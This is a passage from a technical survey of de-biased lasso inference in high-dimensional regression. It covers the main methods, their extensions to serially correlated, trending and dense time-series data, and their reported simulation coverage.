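Three groups developed the method in papers they circulated between 2011 and 2013 and published in journals in 2014. All three use the same correction and differ mainly in how they choose the row Θ̂_j.

Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Confidence Intervals for Low-Dimensional Parameters in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, start from the least-squares formula and replace its exact residuals with the lasso residuals z_j. Their estimator is the shorter form of step 4. For any λ_j, the analyst can compute two quantities before looking at y. The noise factor, ||z_j||/|z_j'X_j|, gives the standard error when multiplied by σ. The bias factor, the largest |z_j'X_k|/||z_j|| over the other predictors k, limits the remainder relative to the standard error. Lowering λ_j reduces the bias factor and usually raises the noise factor. Their algorithm first finds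 a λ_j that keeps the bias factor below √(2 log N) where possible, then lowers λ_j further until the noise factor has risen by 25%. It accepts wider intervals to improve coverage, whereas cross-validation picks the λ_j that best predicts X_j.

Van de Geer and colleagues treat Θ̂ as an estimate of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the population covariance matrix. Their theory therefore requires the rows of Σ⁻¹ to be sparse, with far fewer than T/log N non-zero entries. This means that once a few other predictors are known, the rest must not help predict predictor j. Under this condition and the one on s, they prove that b_j reaches the smallest variance possible for an estimator of its kind. They also extend the correction to logistic regression and other models.

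Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, drop the requirement that Σ⁻¹ be sparse. Θ̂ does not have to be close to Σ⁻¹, because the identity for b − β contains only Θ̂Σ̂ − I. For coefficient j, they therefore choose the row m of Θ̂ that minimises m'Σ̂m, which determines the standard error, while keeping every entry of Σ̂m − e_j within a tolerance μ of zero, where e_j has 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For suitable random predictors, this constraint can be met with high probability using a μ of the order √(log N/T). The method takes about as much computation as a nodewise lasso.

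Minimising the reported variance can make intervals too narrow in small samples, as the two-predictor example shows. With μ = 0.125, the largest error in the nodewise row, the optimal row is (1.083, −0.417). This row restores the first coefficient to exactly 0.5, because errors of opposite sign happen to cancel. But the reported variance factor m'Σ̂m is only 0.90, against 1.33 for least squares. If the lasso kept both predictors in every sample, b_1 would be the least-squares coefficient, and its nominal 95% interval would cover the true value about 89% of the time. The minimisation moves noise from the term used to calculate the standard error into the remainder, which the calculation leaves out. As T grows, μ falls and the discrepancy disappears.

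### Coverage in simulations

Zhang and Zhang tested their intervals with 200 observations and 3,000 predictors, repeating each design 100 times. Six coefficients were large, at about 0.85, and the rest decayed towards zero without reaching it. They deliberately broke the theoretical condition, with s log N/√T equal to 5 in the sparser designs and 17 in the others, where s counts small coefficients only in part. In the easiest design, the plain lasso underestimated the large coefficients by 0.30 on average. The corrected estimates were 0.004 too low on average and varied slightly less than the lasso's. The correction accounts for only part of this improvement because it started from a lasso refitted by least squares, which was already only 0.006 too low.

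Average coverage over all 3,000 coefficients was between 95.6% and 98.6%. Coverage for the six large coefficients was lower in some cases, and fell to 90% in the sparser of the two designs where neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.8. A modified nodewise regression, which leaves the four most correlated predictors unpenalised, raised that figure to 94% but made the typical interval in that design about 50% wider.

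The simulations by van de Geer and colleagues are less favourable to the method. They used 100 observations, 500 predictors and either 3 or 15 non-zero coefficients, drawn between 0 and 2 or between 0 and 4. The table gives coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the non-zero coefficients only.

| Predictors | 3 non-zero coefficients | 15 non-zero coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours correlated at 0.9, relevant predictors side by side | 84–86% | 73–76% |
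| Neighbours correlated at 0.9, relevant predictors scattered | 94–95% | 93–94% |
| Every pair correlated at 0.8 | 87–90% | 44–56% |

The ratio s log N/√T rises from 1.9 with three non-zero coefficients to 9.3 with fifteen, so the decline in coverage is in line with the theory. Coverage for coefficients that were truly zero stayed between 92% and 96% throughout, so an average over all 500 coefficients would hide the decline for the non-zero ones.

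The good result for fifteen scattered predictors is less impressive because the intervals were 2.4 to 4.4 wide, compared with 0.8 when the relevant predictors were side by side. They also became nearly twice as wide when the range of the coefficients doubled, although the noise had not changed. This is probably because the lasso missed much of the signal and the scaled lasso counted it as noise, which inflated σ̂. When every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.8, the intervals instead became narrower as the problem became harder, from about 0.8 wide with three non-zero coefficients to about 0.56 with fifteen.

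That last design also violates the condition on Σ⁻¹, because all 500 entries in each row of Σ⁻¹ are non-zero. A single common factor produces equal correlation between all pairs, so this case matters for macroeconomic series that move together.

For comparison, van de Geer and colleagues ran a residual bootstrap based on the adaptive lasso. When three coefficients were non-zero, the bootstrap intervals covered them between 31% and 85% of the time, worse than the de-biased lasso in all but one design. For zero coefficients, the intervals had almost no width and 100% coverage. When fifteen coefficients were non-zero, the results were mixed, and the bootstrap did better in several designs.

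In twelve designs, Javanmard and Montanari report higher coverage, between 96.6% and 98.1% over all coefficients and between 90% and 100% over the non-zero ones. Their predictors were only weakly correlated, at 0.1 or zero, and their samples were larger. The smaller designs apparently had 600 observations and 1,000 predictors, although the labels in their results table reverse these numbers. They drew the noise only 20 times per design, so with ten non-zero coefficients, a coverage of 90% is calculated from 200 intervals.

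### Adjusting for degrees of freedom

The correction can be systematically too small when the lasso keeps many predictors. Bellec and Zhang (2019), in *De-Biasing The Lasso With Degrees-of-Freedom Adjustment*, fix this by dividing it by 1 − ŝ/T, where ŝ is the number of non-zero coefficients in β̂:

b_j = β̂_j + z_j'(y − Xβ̂) / [(1 − ŝ/T) z_j'X_j].

With 240 observations and 24 selected predictors, this makes the correction 11% larger.

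A simple case shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the predictors are Gaussian and uncorrelated in the population, the analyst knows this and uses the identity matrix for Θ̂, and the lasso keeps exactly the s relevant predictors with the right signs. The unadjusted correction then adds λ to each positive coefficient. But these s predictors still have chance correlations in the sample, and the lasso's shrinkage depends on the inverse of their sample covariance matrix, which averages T/(T − s − 1) times the identity. The lasso therefore removes about λ/(1 − s/T) on average, which is more than the λ added back. If Θ̂ is instead the exact inverse of Σ̂, as it can be when N is well below T, the unadjusted correction is sufficient and the adjustment would overcorrect.

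In this simple case, the shortfall hardly matters for one coefficient: with T = 4,000, s = 120 and λ = 0.055, it is about a tenth of a standard error. In a sum of all 120 positive coefficients, the shortfalls add up faster than the noise does. The bias reaches about 1.2 standard errors, and a nominal 95% interval would cover the true sum about 78% of the time. Bellec and Zhang simulated this kind of sum with 4,000 observations and 6,000 predictors. Without the adjustment, the estimates were clearly too low. They could detect the bias in 200 repetitions even with only 20 non-zero coefficients, and the adjustment removed it.

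Correlation can cause the same problem for a single coefficient. In another design, predictor j was correlated with all 120 relevant predictors in a pattern that matched the signs of their coefficients. The unadjusted b_j was also too low, and the adjustment again removed the bias.

The adjustment also lets the method handle larger s. If the analyst knows Σ, the unadjusted version works when s is well below T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, but fails for some β when s is above that. The adjusted version needs only s log(N/s)/T to be small. In practice Σ is unknown. Bellec and Zhang cite a proof that no method can then give intervals with widths of order 1/√T that are valid for every β with s far above √T, unless Σ⁻¹ has some special structure, such as sparsity. The adjusted version works if both β and row j of Σ⁻¹ have few non-zero entries relative to T/log N, and at least one of them has few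 relative to √T/log N.

### One coefficient at a time

The corrected vector b generally has no zeros, which is why van de Geer and her co-authors call the method desparsifying. An irrelevant predictor that the lasso had dropped gets a small non-zero coefficient that is mostly noise. This noise does not harm an interval for one coefficient, but it adds up over the whole vector. Zhang and Zhang give the total squared error of b as of order σ²N/T, compared with σ²s log N/T for the lasso. With N = 3,000, T = 200 and s = 9, these are 15σ² and 0.36σ². They recommend setting the small entries of b back to zero when estimating the whole vector, and a forecast that uses all of b needs similar care.

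The intervals assume that the analyst chose the coefficient before seeing the results. Among 130 intervals, an average of six or seven will miss the true value even if each has exactly 95% coverage. An analyst who reports only the largest b_j is also likely to report one that noise has pushed upwards. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. For 130 intervals, this widens each one from ± 1.96 to ± 3.55 standard errors.

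Wider intervals help only if the remainder is small. Van de Geer and colleagues simulated tests of all 500 coefficients, using a refined Bonferroni method that should produce any false finding in at most 5% of samples. When neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.9, false findings occurred in 0% to 5% of samples. When every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.8, the rate was 10% to 13% with three non-zero coefficients and 96% to 100% with fifteen. With fifteen, nearly every sample had at least one irrelevant predictor whose corrected coefficient was about 3.9 or more estimated standard errors from zero.

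## De-biasing when observations are correlated over time

The main part of the error in a corrected coefficient b_j is an average over time,

(1/T) Σ_t z_jt u_t / τ̂_j²,

where z_jt is the nodewise residual at date t. The standard error in the previous section treats the products z_jt u_t as independent of one another. In time series they often aren't, and then the standard error is wrong. The bounds on the lasso's errors also rely on independence, and so does the proof that the average is approximately normal.

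### What serial correlation breaks

Suppose the noise and the nodewise residual are independent of each other, but each follows a first-order autoregression: every value equals 0.6 times the previous value plus a new shock. The products then have an autocorrelation of 0.6² = 0.36 at one lag, 0.36² at two lags, and so on. Their long-run variance, which is their variance plus twice the sum of their covariances at all lags, exceeds their ordinary variance by the factor

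1 + 2(0.36 + 0.36² + …) = 2.125.

The correct standard error is therefore 46% larger than the usual one. A nominal 95% interval that ignores the covariances covers the true coefficient 82% of the time, and a longer sample does not improve this coverage.

Persistent predictors alone do not cause this problem, because the products are uncorrelated whenever u_t cannot be forecast from x_t and earlier data. A regression that forecasts one month ahead and includes enough lags may come close to meeting this condition, but one that forecasts twelve months ahead cannot, because neighbouring errors share eleven of their twelve monthly shocks. Economists call such regressions local projections when they use them to trace a shock's effects over successive horizons. *Inference for High-Dimensional Local Projection* (2026) de-biases them with nodewise regressions and proves a central limit theorem for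 the corrected estimates.

The proof of normality in the independent case treats X as fixed and lets only the noise vary. This does not work if x_t includes y_{t−1}, because X then contains past noise, and fixing X fixes most of the noise as well. This dependence on past noise slightly biases even least squares. With a single lag, a true coefficient of 0.6, no intercept and 100 observations, the estimate is about 0.012 too low on average, or 15% of its standard error.

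A forecaster can add lags to the main regression until its errors are unforecastable, but a nodewise regression must use the same set of predictors, whatever their order in time. Suppose y_t follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and x_t contains y_{t−1}, y_{t−2} and y_{t−3}. The nodewise regression for y_{t−2} then predicts it from the values just before and after it, with a coefficient of 0.4 on each. The residual has a correlation of −0.4 with its own previous value. This regression is misspecified as a model of how y evolves, and theorems that assume unforecastable errors do not cover it even when they cover the main regression.

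### Assumptions that fit time series

Adamek and colleagues therefore prove their error bounds for regressions whose errors may be forecastable. They require only that the error u_t be uncorrelated with the predictors in x_t. This is true by construction if β is defined as the coefficients of the best linear forecast, so the theory still applies when the model omits relevant lags. The interval is then for a forecast coefficient, which may have no causal meaning.

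A condition called near-epoch dependence limits the dependence between observations. Under this condition, underlying shocks drive the data, and the shocks close in time to an observation, its near epoch, must determine it almost completely. The error from approximating the observation with only these shocks must shrink fast enough as the window around it widens. In an autoregression with coefficient 0.6, for example, shocks more than ten periods old contribute less than 0.4% of the standard deviation. The shocks can themselves be dependent if the dependence fades as the time between them grows.

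Near-epoch dependence covers the standard stationary autoregressive and moving-average models, and many models in which volatility changes over time. Mixing, a more common condition that requires distant observations to be nearly independent, fails for some simple autoregressions. Near-epoch dependence excludes series with unit roots, and the theory also assumes that β is constant.

Allowing for correlated observations and heavier tails requires a penalty λ that grows faster with the number of predictors, N. The penalty must exceed the largest sample covariance between the noise and any predictor. For independent data with light tails, that maximum grows like √(log N). Under exact sparsity, Adamek and colleagues need λ to grow like N^(1/m), where the data have slightly more than 2m finite moments. With m = 4, going from 100 to 1,000 predictors raises N^(1/m) by 78%, compared with 22% for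 √(log N).

Heavy tails and slowly fading dependence also limit how many predictors the theory allows. If N grows in proportion to T and the number of relevant coefficients stays bounded, m must be above 5 even when dependence fades very quickly, so the predictors and noise need more than ten finite moments. Many financial returns may not have that many. With very light tails and quickly fading dependence, N can grow as any power of T, and the main restriction is again that s must grow more slowly than √T.

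Both the main regression and the nodewise regressions need to be only approximately sparse. Adamek and colleagues point out that exact sparsity would be a poor assumption for the nodewise regressions, because it would imply that many predictors are uncorrelated. Approximate sparsity allows, for instance, an autoregression with infinitely many non-zero coefficients, provided they decline fast enough.

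A factor that moves every series is harder to accommodate. Suppose each of N predictors is the sum of a common factor and its own independent noise, each with variance 1. Every nodewise coefficient is then 1/N. With r = 1/2, the measure of approximate sparsity is the sum of |γ_jk|^(1/2), which is about √N. It therefore grows without limit as the analyst adds series, even though each coefficient shrinks.

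### The interval, step by step

The corrected estimate b_j is the same as for independent data. Only the standard error changes:

1. Fit the lasso and the nodewise regression for predictor j. Keep b_j, τ̂_j², the main residuals û_t and the nodewise residuals z_jt.
2. Multiply the two residuals at each date to get ŵ_t = z_jt û_t.
3. For each lag l, compute the autocovariance Ξ̂_l = Σ_t ŵ_t ŵ_{t−l} / (T − l).
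4. Add them up with declining weights: ω̂_j = Ξ̂_0 + 2 Σ_l (1 − l/Q) Ξ̂_l, for l from 1 to Q − 1.
5. The 95% interval is b_j ± 1.96 √(ω̂_j / (T τ̂_j⁴)).

The formula for independent data uses σ̂²||z_j||²/T instead of ω̂_j. Using the products also allows the noise variance to change over time or with the predictors, because Ξ̂_0 multiplies the squared residuals date by date.

The weights in step 4 come from a 1987 paper by Whitney Newey and Kenneth West. Sample autocovariances at long lags are mostly noise, so the estimator gives them less weight and drops those from lag Q onwards. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it when the true autocovariances are not zero. Adamek and colleagues set Q with an automatic rule that increases it with the persistence of the products and with the cube root of T.

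In the example above, with 240 observations, the rule gives Q = 7 if the analyst knows the persistence. The weighted sum then averages 1.87 times the ordinary variance, below the correct factor of 2.125. As a result, the nominal 95% interval covers the true value about 93% of the time, even before allowing for errors in the residuals or in ω̂_j. This is much better than the 82% coverage without the correction, but still below 95%.

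The choice of λ has to allow for serial correlation too. Adamek and colleagues estimate directly how large the covariances between predictors and noise can become by chance:

1. Start with y minus its mean as the residuals.
2. Estimate the long-run covariance matrix of the N products x_t û_t, using the same declining weights.
3. Draw 1,000 normal vectors with that covariance matrix, record the largest absolute entry in each, and find the 95th percentile of these maxima.
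4. Set λ to 0.8 times this percentile, divided by √T. Fit the lasso and compute new residuals.
5. Return to step 2 until λ changes by less than 1%, for at most 15 rounds.

They use the same procedure for the nodewise penalties. With 100 uncorrelated, standardised predictors and independent noise, the procedure sets λ at about 2.8 standard errors of a least-squares coefficient. Autocorrelation like that in the example makes λ 46% larger. The R package *desla*, written by the same three researchers, implements the de-biased lasso with these long-run standard errors.

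### How often the intervals cover

Adamek and colleagues tested the method on a regression with one lag of y, whose coefficient is 0.6, and N − 1 other predictors. Those predictors come in blocks of five, and each one depends on the values of every series in its block one period and four periods earlier. Five of the predictors have nonzero coefficients when N is 101 or 201, and ten do when N is 501 or 1,001. These coefficients are equal in size and alternate in sign. The researchers also tested the method on a factor model, described below. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the smallest and largest N. The autoregressive designs use 2,000 replications each.

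| Coefficient and design | N | T = 100 | T = 200 | T = 500 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of y, independent shocks | 101 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Lag of y, independent shocks | 1,001 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Other predictor, independent shocks | 101 | 80.9% | 73.1% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| Other predictor, independent shocks | 1,001 | 81.9% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
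| Other predictor, correlated shocks | 101 | 93.6% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Other predictor, correlated shocks | 1,001 | 94.7% | 93.8% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| Factor model | 101 | 89.0% | 85.1% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| Factor model | 1,001 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 88.1% | 89.6% |

With independent shocks, coverage is between 94% and 97% for the lag of y across all sixteen combinations of N and T, but only between 72% and 85% for the first of the other predictors in the same regression. These results barely change when the volatility of the shocks varies over time.

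The interval widths suggest that bias is the cause. With N = 101, moving from 100 to 200 observations shortens the average interval for the other predictor by a third, from 0.38 to 0.26, but coverage falls from 81% to 73%. If the standard errors are right and bias accounts for the whole shortfall in coverage, the bias shrinks more slowly than the interval, from about 0.11 to 0.09, for a true coefficient of −0.45. At 1,000 observations the implied bias is about 0.025, and coverage has partly recovered.

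Adamek and colleagues attribute the poor result to strong correlation within the blocks, which makes the lasso perform badly. In this design, the correlation between any two predictors in a block is about 0.61. The alternating signs worsen the lasso's performance because the effects partly cancel. With N = 101, the second predictor has a coefficient of +0.45, but its covariance with the combined effect of all five is negative, so a lasso with a large penalty is likely to leave it out.

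The design with correlated shocks supports this explanation. In this design, shocks to neighbouring predictors tend to have opposite signs, which lowers the correlation between the first two predictors to about 0.23. Coverage for the other predictor rises to between 89% and 95%, partly because the intervals are about 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide. They are wider because each predictor has less independent variation from which to estimate its coefficient.

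Coverage also depends on tuning. When the researchers varied λ and the nodewise penalty over a grid, some combination gave close to 95% coverage in nearly every case. Coverage was poor when both penalties were large, especially for the other predictor with T = 1,000, and the plug-in rule tends to give values near that region. The usual alternatives did not solve the problem, and the Bayesian information criterion, which led to smaller penalties, generally gave somewhat worse coverage. The good region differed between the two coefficients, so no single adjustment of λ would have helped both.

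In the factor model, one persistent factor drives all the predictors, and the predictors that matter most for y also depend most on the factor. Coverage ranges from 85% to 96% across all sixteen combinations. Adamek and colleagues describe it as improving with N and T, but with 501 or 1,001 predictors it falls from about 95% at T = 100 to around 90% at T = 1,000. The factor has little influence on most of the irrelevant predictors, whose dependence on it weakens further down the list, so macroeconomic data in which one factor moves nearly every variable would be a harder test.

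### Testing whole groups of coefficients

Forecasters often want to know whether one series helps to predict another, a question that involves several lags at once. Under Clive Granger's 1969 definition, now called Granger causality, one series causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other when the forecaster already has all other available information. A regression on two series omits almost all of that information, so a penalised regression on hundreds of series comes closer to the definition.

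The test stacks the corrected coefficients on all the lags in question into a vector b_H and computes

W = T b_H' V̂⁻¹ b_H,

where V̂ is their estimated long-run covariance matrix, scaled so that V̂/T is the covariance matrix of b_H. If the true coefficients are all zero, W follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. For two lags, the 5% test rejects when W exceeds 5.99.

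Adamek and colleagues tried this in VARs with 51 to 501 series and two lags of each. When the coefficients were zero, the 5% test rejected in 5.0% to 10.6% of samples, with no steady improvement as the sample grew. When the first lag had a true coefficient of −0.16, it rejected in about 40% of samples with 100 observations, about 76% with 200, and at least 98% with 500. A false rejection rate near 10% is a moderate error for one test, but an analyst who screens hundreds of series would get up to about twice as many false findings as expected.

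Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2021), in *High-Dimensional Granger Causality Tests with an Application to VIX and News*, build their test on a different penalty, the sparse-group lasso. It replaces the lasso's sum of absolute coefficients with

a||β||₁ + (1 − a) Σ_G ||β_G||₂,

where a is between 0 and 1, each G is a group of coefficients that the analyst defines, and ||β_G||₂ is the square root of the sum of squares in the group. With a = 1 this is the ordinary lasso. With smaller a, the penalty can remove all lags of a series together. The de-biasing step and the nodewise regressions stay the same, and the theory again allows serial correlation and heavy tails.

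Their simulations use the ordinary lasso and set the persistence of both predictors and noise at 0.6, as in the example at the start of this section. The predictors are independent of one another, which should make the problem fairly easy. With 100 observations, whichever lag cut-off they tried, nominal 95% intervals for the non-zero coefficients covered the true values at most 83% of the time with 10 predictors and 75.5% with 200. With 1,000 observations, the highest coverage rates were 94% and 87%. Estimating the long-run variance therefore does not guarantee good coverage in a short sample.

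With 1,000 observations, the intervals in the larger model were about a fifth shorter than those in the smaller one. They should have been about the same length, since the extra predictors were independent of the others. An interval that is a fifth too short covers 88%, which is almost exactly the observed coverage. The standard errors therefore seem to have caused the low coverage here, whereas bias was the more likely cause with Adamek and colleagues' correlated predictors. Babii and colleagues also show that the best lag cut-off depends on the number of predictors, their persistence and their tails, so rules made for small regressions may not work for larger ones.

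In their application, they test whether news predicts the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility computed from option prices. The data are monthly, from January 1990 to June 2017, and the predictors are 22 daily lags of the VIX and measures of how much attention the *Wall Street Journal* gave to each of 180 topics. News about financial crises was significant at the 1% level whichever penalty and weighting scheme they used, while the VIX only weakly predicted such news. Testing 180 topics at the 1% level would produce about two significant results by chance alone, so this result's consistency across methods is stronger evidence than its significance in any single test. The lasso found all the significant topics that the sparse-group lasso found, and some others.

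When estimates are correlated, the Bonferroni correction makes simultaneous intervals wider than they need to be. In *LASSO-Driven Inference in Time and Space* (2021), Victor Chernozhukov, Wolfgang Härdle, Chen Huang and Weining Wang account for this correlation with a bootstrap that preserves serial dependence to approximate the largest error among the coefficients. Adamek and colleagues prove a related result in which the analyst draws normal vectors with the estimated long-run covariance matrix, assuming light tails and rapidly fading dependence.

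### Using the time order in the correction

All the methods so far compute the approximate inverse Θ̂ from the whole sample and then allow for dependence in the standard error. If the predictors follow a VAR with coefficient matrices Φ_p and noise covariance Ω, their inverse covariance matrix depends only on Φ_p and Ω. Jonas Krampe, Jens-Peter Kreiss and Efstathios Paparoditis (2021) therefore build Θ̂ from penalised estimates of these matrices instead of using nodewise regressions. They then simulate series from the fitted VAR and repeat the de-biased estimation on each one to approximate the distribution of the estimates.

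This bootstrap avoids the failure of the naive lasso bootstrap because it resamples a de-biased estimate, and it reproduces the serial dependence implied by the VAR. But it assumes that the VAR is the correct model and that its noise is independent over time. Adamek and colleagues note that it also needs sparsity conditions much like those for nodewise regressions in a VAR: few large entries in each row and column of the coefficient matrices, and a sparse inverse of Ω.

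Yash Deshpande, Adel Javanmard and Mohammad Mehrabi deal more directly with past noise inside X. Their online de-biasing (2020) divides the sample into successive episodes and uses a different approximate inverse M_e in each:

b = β̂ + (1/T) Σ_t M_e(t) x_t (y_t − x_t'β̂).

The analyst computes M_e only from data before episode e, so M_e, like x_t, is already fixed when the noise u_t arrives. Each term M_e(t) x_t u_t therefore has mean zero given the past, and a central limit theorem for such sequences applies. With a single Θ̂ estimated from the full sample, the weight on u_t would depend on later observations, which themselves depend on u_t. The method does not require Σ⁻¹ to be sparse, but its theory for VARs assumes independent Gaussian noise. Adamek and colleagues raise the open question of whether it works with serially correlated noise or a misspecified model.

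Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and Kapetanios (2025), in *High Dimensional Generalised Penalised Least Squares*, remove the serial correlation before the final fit. They model the noise as an autoregression, which for one lag is u_t = φu_{t−1} + ε_t with independent ε_t. They fit a lasso, estimate φ from its residuals, and replace the data with y_t − φ̂y_{t−1} and x_t − φ̂x_{t−1}. The transformed regression has the same β, but its noise is nearly independent over time. They then run a second lasso and the de-biasing step on the transformed data.

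Filtering can make the intervals shorter as well as more accurate. In the running example, where predictors and noise both have persistence 0.6, it removes the serial correlation from both. The variance of the corrected coefficient falls from 2.125/T to 1/T, so a valid interval is 31% narrower than one based on the original regression and its long-run variance. Chronopoulos and colleagues also find substantial gains in precision over the de-biased lasso in simulations. In a forecasting application, they report that the filtered lasso was more accurate than the ordinary lasso and the other estimators they tried.

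The method requires strict exogeneity, meaning that the noise at each date must be unrelated to the predictors at all other dates, because the filtered noise contains u_{t−1} and the filtered predictors contain x_t. If x_t includes y_{t−1}, it contains u_{t−1} by definition, so the method excludes lagged values of y and therefore VARs. Other predictors can also violate the condition. For example, if a central bank raises interest rates after unexpectedly high inflation, the interest rate at t depends on the noise in an inflation equation at t − 1. Strict exogeneity therefore rules out many of the regressions that macroeconomic forecasters use.

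### De-biased ridge without sparsity

Most of these methods need β to be at least approximately sparse. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, keeps every predictor and suits data in which many of them have small effects. Lahiry and Tieplova (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, show how to de-bias ridge estimates for time series without assuming sparsity. They let N and T grow together with their ratio fixed. The ridge estimate of the whole vector β then remains inaccurate however much data there is, but intervals for individual coefficients are still possible.

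The predictors fall into a few groups. Within each group, ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same factor on average, so the correction divides the estimates by that factor to remove the bias. The factor depends on the penalty, the ratio of N to T and the persistence of the predictors, and the theory assumes all three are known.

The standard error is harder to estimate because it depends on the other coefficients. In a sparse model, the lasso estimates the rest of β well enough that its errors have little effect on b_j. In a dense model, a large part of the other predictors' effects remains unestimated and acts like extra noise. The size of this noise depends on the average squared coefficient in each group. Lahiry and Tieplova estimate these averages and σ² together from the variation in y and its covariances with the predictors, without estimating every coefficient accurately.

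The intervals are wide even in a simple case where the observations are independent and twice as numerous as the predictors, the noise variance is 1, and each coefficient is 1 or −1. The predictors are scaled by 1/√N so that their combined effect stays bounded. At the best penalty, the formulas imply that ridge shrinks each coefficient to 59% of its value on average and that the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.84. The 95% interval is then the estimate ± 1.65, which includes zero most of the time. Adding more data does not narrow it if the number of predictors grows in proportion.

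The design is also very restrictive. All predictors are Gaussian and mutually independent. Each group follows a first-order autoregression with a known coefficient, and the noise is independent over time and of the predictors. These assumptions exclude lags of y, correlated macroeconomic series and the overlapping errors of long-horizon forecasts. Lahiry and Tieplova ran 2,000 simulations in each of two settings, one with 250 predictors and 500 observations and the other with 500 predictors and 1,000 observations. The standardised errors were close to normal in both, with small deviations in the tails in the larger setting. They report no coverage rates. They name dependence between predictors as an important next step towards inference in VARs with many small coefficients.

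## De-biasing with trending or changing series

The theory so far assumes stationary series and constant coefficients, but many economic series are not stationary. In *Cointegrated Regressors*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) examine monthly data for the euro area and its member countries. When they regress each series on its own previous value, the coefficient is at least 0.90 for 92% of the series.

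### Three kinds of persistence

A series has a unit root if each value equals the previous value plus a stationary shock. The log of a share price index behaves roughly this way, so a 5% fall stays in the level until other shocks offset it. If the shocks are independent, the series is a random walk and its standard deviation grows in proportion to the square root of time.

A local-to-unity series has an autoregressive coefficient of 1 + c/T, where c is a fixed number and T is the sample size. The coefficient gets closer to 1 as the sample grows, so even in theory more data never make it easy to tell apart from 1. The log earnings-price ratio of the S&P 500, for example, has an estimated coefficient of 0.993 over the 784 months from January 1960 to April 2025. That makes c about −5.5, and a shock takes about eight years to lose half its effect.

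Unit-root series are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. For instance, short and long interest rates may each wander without limit while the gap between them keeps returning to its average.

### Why the correction fails

Suppose an analyst regresses a random walk x_t, which starts at zero and has shocks e_t, on its own previous value. The true coefficient is 1, and the estimation error has the same sign as

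Σ x_{t−1}e_t = (x_T² − Σ e_t²)/2.

With normal shocks of variance 1, x_T²/T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it is below 1 in 68% of samples. Σ e_t²/T converges to 1, so the estimate is too low about 68% of the time, however long the sample.

This skew carries over to a forecasting regression if shocks to the predictor are correlated with the noise. When share prices jump, the month's return rises and the earnings-price ratio falls, so the estimated effect of the ratio on later returns is too high on average. Economists call this Stambaugh bias, after Robert Stambaugh's 1999 analysis. As T grows, the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error if the series are stationary, but not if they have a unit root.

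The nodewise regression also fails. Independent random walks often look related because each drifts for long stretches, and the coefficients from regressing one on others vary from sample to sample, even when the samples are long. This conflicts with the sparsity the nodewise lasso needs. Its residuals remain highly persistent, so their average product with the noise is not approximately normal.

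Finally, the predictors differ in scale. Over 600 periods, a random walk with unit shocks has a typical sample standard deviation of about 10. A coefficient of 0.02 on it moves the forecast as much as a coefficient of 0.2 on a stationary predictor with standard deviation 1, but its plain lasso penalty is only a tenth as large. A λ large enough to control the random walks' coefficients sets the stationary predictors' coefficients to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply each |β_j| in the penalty by the predictor's sample standard deviation, which many packages do by default.

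### A less persistent instrument

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *LASSO Inference for High Dimensional Predictive Regressions*, repair the correction by replacing the predictor of interest, in the nodewise step only, with a less persistent series built from it. Such a stand-in is called an instrument. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the lasso with the scaled penalty and keep the residuals.
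2. Build the instrument ζ_t = ρζ_{t−1} + (x_jt − x_{j,t−1}), with ρ = 1 − 5/√T, and divide it by its standard deviation.
3. Run a lasso of the instrument on the other N − 1 predictors and keep the residuals r.
4. Compute b_j = β̂_j + r'(y − Xβ̂)/r'X_j, with standard error σ̂||r||/|r'X_j|.

With T = 600, ρ is 0.80. If x_j is a random walk, a shock has a permanent effect on x_j, but its effect on the instrument halves in about three periods. As T grows, the instrument's correlations with the other predictors go to zero, so a sparse nodewise regression becomes plausible again. If x_j is stationary, the instrument is close to x_j in a large sample, and the method reduces to the ordinary de-biased lasso. The analyst therefore doesn't need to test for a unit root first.

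In the simulations, at least a third of the predictors have roots at or near one, and the rest are stationary. The table gives coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the coefficient on one unit-root predictor, whose true value is zero. The last column is an infeasible benchmark, least squares using only that predictor and those with nonzero true coefficients.

| N | T | De-biased lasso with instrument | Ordinary de-biased lasso | Least squares benchmark |
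|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 200 | 94.0% | 56.2% | 85.0% |
| 150 | 600 | 93.9% | 39.8% | 85.9% |
| 450 | 200 | 93.6% | 49.2% | 84.3% |
| 450 | 600 | 93.4% | 25.8% | 85.6% |

The benchmark has no penalty, so its coverage shortfall of about ten points comes from Stambaugh bias alone. The ordinary de-biased lasso does much worse, presumably because its correction also leaves shrinkage bias. More data make it worse still because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. With N = 450 and T = 600, the instrument widens the typical interval by about a third, from 0.075 to 0.099. When the shocks to the predictors are themselves autocorrelated, coverage with the instrument falls to between 90% and 93%. For a stationary predictor, both versions cover about 92% to 95% of the time.

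These rates all concern a true coefficient of zero. In the stationary simulations described earlier, non-zero coefficients were the harder case.

The theory also assumes light tails and noise that can't be predicted from past data, which rules out the overlapping errors of long-horizon forecasts. It requires s, the number of relevant predictors, to grow more slowly than T^(1/8), compared with roughly √T for stationary data. Under the T^(1/8) limit, doubling s takes 256 times as much data.

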